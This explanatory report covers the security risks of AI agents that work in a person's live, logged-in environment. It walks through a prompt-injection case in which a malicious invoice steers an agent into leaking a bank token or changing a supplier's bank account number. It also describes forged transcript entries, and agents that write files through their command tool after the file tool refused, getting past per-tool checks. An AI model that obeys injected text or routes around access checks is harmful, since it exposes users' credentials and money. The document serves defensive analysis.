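# Security risks of AI agents that share a live user environment with people and other programs

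## Agents, sandboxes and live user environments

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Many agents now work on a person's own computer or phone, or in accounts where the person is already logged in, while the person and other programs use the same files, screens and passwords. Security engineers usually run untrusted programs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. An agent on a person's everyday laptop may have no sandbox, or one that still allows broad access. Private data can then leak, the agent can overwrite work the person has just done, and its mistakes can affect people and programs that had no part in the task.

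### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or press a button itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that the model can request a tool, but a harness has to execute the request. The harness is the program around the model that carries out its requests and returns the results. A tool is any action the harness offers, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking on a screen. A tool call is the model's structured request for a tool, containing the tool's name and inputs.

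*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a note of the folder the agent is working in. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it's a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

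Two features of this loop matter for security. First, the tool calls change the machine as they run, so the closing message ("I added the file you asked for") is only part of the agent's output. Second, the model has only the information about the machine that the harness has put in the prompt. A file list returned forty calls ago can remain there unchanged even if the folder's contents have changed since. Some harnesses partly compensate for this. The harness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a note to the conversation when a file that the model read earlier has changed on disk.

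*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart, through the scaffolding that programmers use to run tests, to the layer around a model. Macedo requires an agent harness to have a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A harness that blocks access to a certain file has such a control. A line in the prompt that forbids the agent to open the file can look the same to a user, but it does not meet the requirement because the model may fail to follow it.

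Agents also differ in how they operate a computer. Some work mainly through files and typed commands. Others read screenshots and then click, type and scroll as a person would. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes these under "computer-using agents", along with agents for web pages and hardware devices. One product can combine several methods. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the agent first tries a direct connection to a service such as Gmail, then a browser, and operates the screen if neither works.

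### What a sandbox can provide

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), sandboxing an agent means setting explicit limits on each component that runs code: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials (such as passwords or keys) without an explicit grant. Engineers can build these limits in several ways, from rules the operating system enforces on one process to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

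That definition concerns authority alone. A well-built sandbox can give three further things, which are easy to overlook because they tend to come free with a fresh copy. The full set is:

- Limited authority: the agent can reach only what somebody has placed within its reach.
- Exclusive use: nobody else edits the files or moves the windows during the task, so what the agent saw a minute ago still holds.
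- Disposable state: the operator can delete the whole environment and start another, so a ruined file costs a restart.
- Data on which nobody else depends: the files are copies or samples, and no colleague, customer or other program treats them as true.

Disposable state is different from the absence of dependants, because somebody can act on bad data before anyone restores the good version. For example, restoring yesterday's price list from a backup does not recall the quotations that went out this morning at the wrong prices.

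A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin writes that Codex describes its sandbox to the model as applying only to the command tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic likewise defines sandboxing in Claude Code as file and network isolation for its command tool. An agent can therefore run its commands in a sandbox and operate a browser outside one.

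### What a live environment contains

A live environment is the computer, phone or accounts that a person and their programs are using while the agent works. Files are its most obvious part. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for copying entire running desktops, which also had to account for open windows, browser tabs, cookies, the clipboard, terminal sessions, local services, network connections and the temporary data that applications keep. Cookies are especially important because they keep a browser logged in to a website after the person has typed the password.

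An agent working in a live user environment sees the screen through screenshots, which capture everything visible, including private information about other people. It may also use the keyboard and the clipboard, which may still hold something the user copied. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, an agent in a browser can act on pages where the user is already signed in, and the website may treat its clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. Anthropic tells users that "computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications", and gives the example that clicking a link in an email program may open Chrome even though the user never gave the agent permission to use it.

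The environment also extends beyond the machine. When a cloud service syncs a folder across several devices, it copies each change to all of them. For this reason, *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats files, databases and online services as one shared body of state. In its example, an agent sends one request to a web service, which starts background jobs, calls other services, writes files and changes a database, although the agent did not ask for any of those steps individually.

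### An accountant and her October invoices

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to check October's invoices against the ledger on her laptop and correct any mismatches. The invoices and the ledger are in one folder. She keeps editing the ledger while the agent works, because other clients' payments are coming in. An accounting program reads the ledger to calculate balances. The folder also holds the program's settings file, which contains a bank token, a secret string that the bank accepts in place of a password. A cloud service syncs the folder to her other devices.

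The accountant, the agent and two other programs now use the folder. The accountant reads the invoices and writes to the ledger. The agent reads the invoices and the ledger, writes corrections, and can read the settings file if a search of the folder turns it up. The accounting program reads the ledger and the token. The sync program reads every file that changes and writes into the folder when a change arrives from another device. Neither program can distinguish a tentative entry by the agent from one that the accountant has checked.

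To run the same task on a disposable copy, somebody copies the invoices and the ledger into a virtual machine, leaves out the settings file, and blocks all network traffic except the connection to the model. If the agent misreads an invoice or deletes half the ledger, the damage affects only the copy. The accountant's edits cannot conflict with the agent's, since the two are working on different files. But the agent's ledger lacks every entry the accountant makes after the files are copied, and somebody has to transfer the agent's corrections to the original, by hand or with a tool. The agent also cannot fetch new transactions from the bank if the task turns out to need them.

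Ang and colleagues draw a similar contrast with taxes. An agent that reads financial records to estimate last quarter's revenue leaves behind only its estimate. If the agent also reconciles the records and files the returns, each change it makes to the data has legal or financial consequences. The accountant's agent would be writing to such records. The table shows what she gives up when the agent works in the live folder.

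| A well-built sandbox can give | A live environment has instead | On the accountant's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | The reach of the person's own account and logins | The agent can open the settings file and read the bank token, which it does not need for matching invoices |
| Exclusive use | A person and several programs at work on the same things | She adds payments to the ledger after the agent has read it |
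| Disposable state | Lasting changes, with whatever backups happen to exist | If the agent deletes an invoice, the sync service may delete it on her other devices too |
| Data on which nobody else depends | Records that other people and programs treat as true | The accounting program calculates balances from a half-corrected ledger |

### Partly live arrangements

Few real arrangements fall entirely on one side of that table. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), built for coding agents on Apple computers, runs the agent in a small virtual machine that starts afresh for each session. It also mounts the user's current folder in that machine, so the agent works on the real files, not a copy. Prasakis openly accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the folder. Outside the folder the agent's authority is much narrower, and the login for its own model service stays outside the virtual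 machine. Inside the folder all four protections are gone, because the files are real, other programs can write to them, and discarding the virtual machine does not restore them. If the accountant ran her agent this way, it could not reach her other documents, but the ledger and the bank token would be as exposed as before.

Other products can split a single task between a disposable environment and the user's live one. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with Cowork*, a Cowork agent runs its code in an isolated environment on the company's servers, but it reaches the user's files and browser through a desktop program when a task needs them.

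Exclusive use also comes in degrees. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* describes an agent that works on the computer alongside the user, with its own cursor. The agent still takes control of whichever application it is operating, and OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* advises against running two tasks in the same application because the agent then has trouble keeping track of the window. On recent versions of macOS, Anthropic's agent works in background windows and generally waits while the person is typing. These measures keep two parties from using the same pointer or window at once, but they do not reserve the file being edited, which the accountant may have open in another program.

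Asking about each property for each resource is therefore more informative than asking whether an agent "has a sandbox". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about files, noting that a sandbox cannot prevent misuse of files the agent can access inside it.

### Why people choose the live setting

People run agents on their everyday computers mainly because the materials for the task are already there. Huang and colleagues compare this with two alternatives. A cloud workspace protects the user's computer, but the user has to move data and applications to a provider's machine. A separate computer contains the damage, but it costs money and is cut off from the user's current work. The everyday computer gives the agent access to that work, which also puts the work at risk. OpenAI's advice reflects the same trade-off. It recommends that users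 sign in beforehand to the applications and services the agent will need, so that it runs more smoothly.

Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents about sandboxes. Of these, 38.2% were using one, 10.3% had stopped using one, and 51.5% had never used one. Among the 33 with experience of sandboxes, eight reported trouble with networking, eight had to set up tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Most of these complaints are about lacking what the live environment already provides. Of the people without a sandbox, 60% had never considered one, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Prasakis recruited through a professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and treats the figures as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary users may well be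 lower.

Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking software tests, builds and access to graphics processors. Of the six major harnesses they compared, three had a command sandbox that was off by default, two had one that was on by default but offered to rerun failed commands outside it, and one had none. They write that repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it altogether.

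Anthropic strongly advises against using its screen-operating agent to manage financial accounts or to work in applications that hold other people's personal information. The accountant's invoices and bank connection fall under that warning, but the agent needs both to finish the job.

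## The user's authority and content written by others

The accountant's agent runs under her account on the laptop. An operating system usually decides what a program may open by checking whose account it runs under, so it treats the agent's requests as hers. But the invoices come from suppliers, and anyone who knows her address can send one. When an agent has its user's permissions and reads text that strangers wrote, a stranger can exploit those permissions through the text, without breaking into anything.

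### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is permission a program has because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes it as a condition in which naming a resource is enough to act on it. On the accountant's laptop, the agent needs only the path of the settings file to read the bank token.

Ordinary programs also have ambient authority. A user's accounting program could open her holiday photos, but it doesn't because its developer wrote code that never looks for them. An agent's model instead chooses each file and command based on what is in its prompt at that moment, so the agent's next step could be anything the account permits.

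Huang and colleagues measured how far this authority exceeds what tasks use. They ran the computer-using agent Agent S3 on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks for testing such agents, and recorded which files and system calls it used. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. The machine offered over 400 system calls and more than 100,000 files. Across tasks such as browsing and coding, the agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

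People who did the same tasks by hand had a similarly small footprint, so they too had more permission than the tasks required. The counts are also a poor measure of danger, since a single file out of 100,000 may hold the bank token. The researchers recorded the footprint while the tasks ran, but anyone who wants to restrict an agent beforehand has to predict it.

### One malicious invoice

A program becomes a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use authority that the outsider lacks. With agents, the usual means is prompt injection: text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The accountant's case could go like this:

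1. A stranger emails her an invoice in the name of a real supplier. The stranger cannot read her folder, her ledger or her bank token.
2. She saves the attachment with October's other invoices. Below the amounts is a paragraph, worded like a note on payment procedure, with a request to send the accounting program's settings to an outside address.
3. The agent opens the invoice to check the total. The harness adds the invoice's text to the prompt that already contains her request.
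4. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job. It produces one tool call to read the settings file and another to send an email.
5. The harness runs both under her account. The operating system opens the file because she may open it, and the mail service sends the message because she is logged in.

Each check correctly confirmed that the accountant's account was allowed to take this action, but none examined where the idea for it came from.

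Bouras and colleagues trace the problem to a split between the harness, which has the user's privileges, and the model, which names the resources to use them on. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, also class prompt injection as a confused-deputy attack. They point out that the user's request, tool results and file contents all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that each of the four agents in its case study (OpenClaw and three similar assistants that run on the user's own machine) puts trusted and untrusted material into a single context.

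*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed injected text to extract data without any action by the user.

The stranger may not need the token. Suppose the invoice gives a new bank account number for the supplier, with a note that the number in the ledger is out of date. The agent updates the ledger, which is the kind of edit the accountant asked for, and in November she pays the wrong account.

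### The same invoice without her accounts

If the task runs on the disposable copy in the virtual machine, the model reads the same paragraph and may follow it just as readily. But it cannot open the settings file, because nobody copied the file in, and it cannot send the email, because the machine has neither her mail login nor a route to a mail server. The attempt leaves two failed calls in the log. The altered bank number is more dangerous, because somebody may copy it into the real ledger along with the agent's legitimate corrections.

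The absence of her accounts and files protected her, and an isolated machine that connects to them gives much less protection. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives an example in which a user asks Gemini, Google's assistant, to explain a $389 electricity bill using the utility's website and old statements in the user's email. Gemini browses and runs code in virtual machines in Google's cloud, but it still has to read the inbox, where a spoofed message may contain instructions to collect details from other emails and send them to an outside link. Google scans incoming content for injections, but it says no detector catches every attempt, so it also applies fixed rules, outside the model, about which addresses the agent may open or pass information to.

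Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops one site from reading another's data. A page with a malicious advertisement therefore cannot read the bank page in the next tab, but a browser agent can read both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) summarises tests by University of Washington researchers of seven browsers with agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data belonging to other sites.

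### Access checks in single tools

Engineers have spent decades dealing with programs that misuse an account's authority, and Li and colleagues examined how much of that work has been applied to agents. Their paper's title refers to a processor's privilege levels, called rings. The core of the operating system runs in ring 0 with full control, and ordinary programs run in an outer ring with less. Li and colleagues compare an agent to a system with only ring 0, because whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, even if a stranger's text prompted it.

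Researchers looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks in agents' documentation, source code and the research literature. Only 11 had a full counterpart, and 65 had none. Another 26 had a weakened one, in which protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. The remaining 14 worked differently enough in agents that the old reasoning about them no longer holds. Seven of the full counterparts are plain functions, such as reading a file. The other four are protections at the boundary between the agent and the machine, with nothing comparable inside the agent.

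The total of 65 does not measure risk, because the list gives a debugger the same weight as the separation of privileges. Most of the verdicts (84) also rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms directly. Sixteen behaved as predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two turned out to exist in weakened form after all.

Those tests used three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, in fresh containers without internet access and with the same model behind each. In some runs a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to show what the harness would block regardless of the model's decisions. The main finding was that access checks apply to individual tools rather than to the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working folder, but its command tool did not apply the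 same check. In each of five runs with the real model and no attacker, the agent completed its task by writing the file with the command tool, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but in all three products, commands reached an internal machine. In another test, only one writing tool detected that a file had changed since the agent read it.

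A user's exposure depends on the agent's settings. By default, Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. Users are most exposed in modes that skip these protections.

Li and colleagues judge defences by three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for any mechanism that controls access. Every access must pass through the mechanism, the program it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough to verify. A sentence in the prompt that forbids the agent to open the settings file meets none of these criteria. A check in the file tool alone does not cover every access, so the accountant's token is safe only if every other tool that can read files applies the check too.

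Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a second model as a monitor to approve or reject actions. Li and colleagues fed these monitors five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty message or a dropped connection, and both blocked the action each time. The monitors allowed 30 of 30 harmless actions in one product and 14 of 15 in the other. However, a monitor has to read the action it is judging, and the agent wrote that text, possibly under the influence of an injection. The researchers did not test whether such text could mislead a monitor. They also left out browser and screen-operating agents, and they measured whether boundaries hold rather than how often attacks succeed.

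### Other programs in the same account

Hostile text can also arrive by routes other than email. The sync service may deliver a file from a colleague's infected computer, and the harness may put an add-on's description straight into the agent's prompt. OpenClaw users can install "skills", which are packages of instructions that sometimes include programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* notes that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Such a package can attack both through text given to the model and through code that runs directly on the machine.

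Other programs can also read the agent's secrets. In tests by Li and colleagues, a process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user. Programs often keep keys for online services in these variables, so a malicious program on the accountant's laptop could take the agent's keys without involving the model. The researchers also asked the agent in each product to read such a secret five times. The agent in Codex CLI printed it every time, and the one in Claude Code printed it four times. In Gemini CLI the model masked the secret every time, but no harness prevented the agent from reading it.

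The agent's records also outlast the task. After all 15 runs, the session transcript still contained web content that the agent had fetched. When the researchers deleted a note the agent had written, a copy remained in the transcript. If the agent has read the accountant's bank token even once, the transcript may contain it long after she has moved the settings file somewhere safer.

Write access to the transcript is more dangerous than read access because a program can use it to forge messages from the user. When resuming a session, all three harnesses loaded a forged entry as a user message in eight of eight runs each. An attacker who can edit the saved session therefore doesn't have to disguise an instruction as part of other content, such as an invoice.

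Harm can also pass in the other direction, from the agent to programs that rely on the files it changes. Suppose the accounting program's settings file contains both the bank's web address and the token. Injected text leads the agent to replace that address with the address of the attacker's server. When the accounting program next starts, it reads its settings and sends the token to the attacker. The agent's log contains only a one-line edit, and a monitor that checks the agent for outgoing data would find nothing, because the accounting program sent the token.

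### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection, but the rates mean little without the setting and the number of attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of late 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from Anthropic's own tests of its browser extension. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the July 2026 model and its predecessor. The figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and from Cross's article, a second-hand account.

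| Model | Attack setting | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser agent against an attacker that adapts | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-operating agent | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
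| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-operating agent | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
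| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material that tools return | Average over attack attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's score for indirect injection | Overall score, 97.13% resisted | 2.87% | Cross |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it operated a screen and the attacker had 200 attempts. An agent on a live desktop is much closer to the screen test.

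More recent models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic writes that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate.

Success rates for one attempt and for many are hard to convert into each other. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7% would then give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The attempts are evidently not independent, and some targets probably fail within a few attempts while others resist many. A user therefore cannot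 calculate the risk of a year's email from a single-attempt rate. Repeated attempts still help the attacker, since the rate rose more than thirteenfold between one attempt and a hundred.

### A low rate in a logged-in session

It is reasonable to argue that better models are solving the problem. Gray Swan's attack success rate for 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, and the browser test found no successful attacks. A fraudster who sends the accountant one ordinary fake invoice will probably fail against such a model, and might have more success deceiving the accountant herself.

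With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks. They are not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the tests left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

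An attacker can also subscribe to the same product, test 200 versions of an invoice on their own laptop and send only the one that worked. The accountant then receives a single email, but the single-attempt success rate doesn't apply because the attacker has already made many attempts. The attacker can also send the same invoice to 10,000 businesses. If 2% of their agents followed its instructions, 200 would be compromised. This example is an illustration, not a forecast. TechRepublic stresses that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Many such emails would never reach an agent, and most criminals lack an attack model like the one OpenAI trained for its tests.

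Tests also differ from live sessions in whether state persists. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team tests its browser agent on thousands of simulated websites, starting every run from the same clean state so that no side effects carry over. That is good experimental practice, but the accountant's laptop keeps its state. In all three products Li and colleagues tested, a note that an agent saved in its memory file returned to the model's input in the next session. If an injection only saves a note, a test that ends with the session could count it as a failed attack.

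Reports on the current state of defence are also more mixed than the best results suggest. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. As a security company, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that result. OpenAI has the opposite interest, but it warned in December 2025 that prompt injection against its Atlas browser agent was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

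The harm done by the 2% of injections that still succeed depends on the agent's authority. In a sandbox without accounts, a successful injection damages only a copy. In the accountant's logged-in session, it can reach the bank token, her mail and every site where she is signed in. Reducing the success rate from 5.5% to 2.0% removes almost two-thirds of the successful injections in that test, but it doesn't limit the harm each remaining one can do.

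### Permissions for one task

CapScope, a system built by Bouras and colleagues, restricts what a deceived agent can do and does not try to recognise malicious text. The harness keeps a list of capabilities for each agent. Each capability is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test on the details of the tool call. For example, a capability might permit writing to any path inside the folder "src". The harness runs a call only if one of the agent's capabilities has the right effect and the call passes that capability's test.

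Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call proposes the permissions the task will need. This call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. Ordinary code checks the proposal and turns it into a fixed upper limit on permissions, which the harness stores outside the model's prompt. Text that an agent reads later can change which permissions the agent requests, but it cannot raise the limit.

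When the main agent delegates part of the work to a sub-agent, CapScope gives the sub-agent a smaller set of permissions within the ceiling. Current products don't do this by default. In all 45 of Li and colleagues' test runs, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder if and only if its parent agent could.

Dividing permissions among sub-agents matters because an attacker may want an action that the task requires. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, a developer asks for a repair to login software. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. The test output contains a planted request to replace a security key in an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task has to allow edits to source files because the repair requires them. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the planted request has no permission to write, so the harness refuses the edit.

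The researchers tried this on five small repairs to Python programs. They planted an instruction in one of five places, including a readme file, a code comment and the test output, and ran each combination three times under each of four permission schemes. That made 300 runs, or 75 per scheme.

| Permission scheme | Injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
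| One fixed list of prohibitions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, which all agents share | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list, which covered familiar hazards such as password files and destructive commands, made practically no difference. The injected actions were ordinary project work, such as running a local utility, which no list of obvious dangers would include. Under CapScope the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of 75 runs, so the improvement came from the harness rather than from a more sceptical model. All three successful attacks came through a project instruction file that the harness automatically loads for the agent. Bouras and colleagues explain that a permission grant can be wider than the subtask needs, and that injected text can influence which permissions the main agent requests for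 a sub-agent.

The model completed four fewer repairs under CapScope than under ambient authority and took more than twice as long on average. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit and raised the mean; the median was 208 seconds. Part of the delay came from the model repeating calls that the harness had blocked. Of the seven repairs that failed under CapScope, two failed because the initial proposal left out a permission the repair needed. In another three, the tests passed at the end, but the session had run out of time.

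These results are for one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, with deliberately strong injections. The rate under ambient authority, 47 of 75, is far above recent rates for leading models, so it isn't typical. The comparison between the schemes is more informative, though it is based on only five small repairs.

For the accountant, a ceiling could allow the agent to read the invoices and to read and write the ledger. One sub-agent would read the invoices and another would edit the ledger. The harness would refuse a direct request to read the settings file, whatever text the invoice contained. Three weaknesses remain. CapScope allows commands that can search outside what an agent is permitted to read, and Bouras and colleagues say that it does not protect confidentiality without a sandbox around the commands. The initial model call reads file names, which they assumed to be harmless, but a supplier chooses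 the name of an attachment. The method also needs tool calls that identify what they affect. A request to write a file includes a path, but a click includes only a position on the screen, and its effect depends on what is there.

CapScope would not stop the invoice with the changed bank number either. The accountant asked the agent to write to the ledger, and the permission to do so covers a false number as well as a true one. To catch the change, someone has to compare the number with a source the sender does not control, for instance by phoning the supplier.

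## Changes made between the agent's look and its action

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, and with only the permissions its task requires. The accountant keeps adding payments to the ledger while her agent corrects it, and the agent bases each correction on a copy it read earlier.

### The check-to-use gap

The check-to-use gap is the time between when an agent observes a state and when it acts on that state. Security engineers call the resulting flaw TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name. If an attacker makes the name point to a different file between the check and the opening, the program opens the wrong file.

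At every step, there is a gap between the agent's look and its action because the model takes time to choose what to do. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld desktop tasks and found a mean of 6.51 seconds from screenshot to click, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The agent sees nothing new until its next screenshot, whereas a person reaching for a button keeps looking at it and usually notices if it moves.

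Most changes between the agent's look and its action are harmless. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) defines the harmful ones. Let s₁ be the state when the agent looks and s₂ the state when its action arrives. Bind(a, s) is whatever the action a refers to in state s, such as a particular button or price. A change is harmful when s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂). If only the on-screen clock has advanced, the states differ but the click still reaches the same button. If an advertisement has loaded and pushed the button down, the click lands on the advertisement instead.

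People, ordinary programs and attackers can all cause such changes. The accountant may type in a payment, or the sync service may deliver a newer file from her other computer. These changes conflict with the agent's action largely by chance, because neither is timed to fall between the agent's look and its action. A malicious web page can choose its timing by waiting a second after loading, when an agent is likely to be between its screenshot and its click, and then moving a button. An attacker can therefore cause a conflict almost every time, even where conflicts are rare in ordinary work.

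### A lost update in the ledger

Suppose the ledger's total is 1,000 and the file is at version 7. The agent and the accountant each want to add an amount.

| Event | Ledger on disk | Agent's copy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the ledger | 1,000 (version 7) | 1,000 (version 7) |
| The accountant adds a payment of 200 | 1,200 (version 8) | 1,000 (version 7) |
| The agent adds a correction of 50 to its copy and writes the result | 1,050 (version 9) | 1,050 |

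The total should be 1,250. The accountant's payment has disappeared without an error message, although both parties calculated correctly from the numbers they had. This is a lost update, in which one party erases another's change by writing back an older copy.

A conditional write prevents the agent from overwriting a change it hasn't seen. The agent's tool sends the new total with the condition "only if the ledger is still at version 7". The ledger is now at version 8, so the system refuses the write. The agent then reads the current total of 1,200, adds 50 and sends 1,250 on the condition that the ledger is still at version 8. Many databases and web services support such conditions. An ordinary file has no version number, but a tool can check whether its modification time or a fingerprint of its contents has changed.

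The tool could also send "add 50" instead of a finished total. The result would then be 1,250 whichever addition came first. However, if the accountant had already corrected the same mismatch herself, the ledger would contain the 50 twice. A refused write would at least make the agent look at the ledger again.

The agent's update can also be lost. If the accountant has the ledger open with unsaved changes, the file on disk is still at version 7, so the agent's write passes the check. When she saves, her program may overwrite the agent's correction unless it detects that the file has changed.

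### The chance of an accidental conflict

In a simple model where relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance of at least one change during a gap of length g between the agent's look and its action is 1 − exp(−r × g). With one relevant change every ten minutes on average and a gap of 20 seconds, r × g is 20/600, which gives about 3.3% per step. Over 50 such steps, the chance that at least one action is based on an outdated state is 1 − exp(−50 × 20/600), or about 81%.

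| Gap per step | Chance per step | Chance over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3.3% | 81% |
| 6.5 seconds, close to Xu's mean | 1.1% | 42% |
| 0.13 seconds | 0.02% | 1.1% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often relevant changes occur on an accountant's laptop. The model assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant rate, every step has the same gap, and every relevant change during a gap causes a conflict. People tend to work in bursts. At the same average rate, bursts make a completely undisturbed task more likely, but when a burst does disrupt a task, it can cause several conflicts at once. The formula doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses when to make the change.

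The gap between the agent's look and its action may also be much longer than one step. If an agent reads the ledger once, spends 50 steps of 20 seconds each on the invoices and then writes its corrections, it has a single gap of almost 17 minutes, and its chance of a conflict is also 81%.

### Gaps between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined agents that use tools for email, calendars, banking and similar services. They began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests for agents, and removed the prompt-injection tasks and any task with fewer than two tool calls. They labelled the remaining 66 by hand, counting a task as vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it had not changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. This count shows how common the pattern is in office work, not how often it causes harm.

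The researchers tried three defences with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so specific that they left few other ways to do the task.

Another defence was a monitor meant to stop the agent before it completed a risky pair of tool calls, in which one call checks something and the other relies on the result. GPT-4o had judged from the tools' descriptions which tools could form such pairs. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. It lacked the information it needed, because a tool's description doesn't show whether a particular request depends on the earlier result.

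The most effective defence combined two calls into one tool, so that ordinary code ran the second call immediately after the first. In a simulated Slack workspace, this reduced the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. The gap shrinks because the model doesn't run between the calls, so the method suits cases where code can derive the second call from the first. If the accountant's agent has to judge whether an invoice matches a ledger entry, the model has to run between reading and writing, so the gap remains.

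With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may include only the cases that the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, the true share was much higher both with and without the defences.

### Files that changed before the agent wrote

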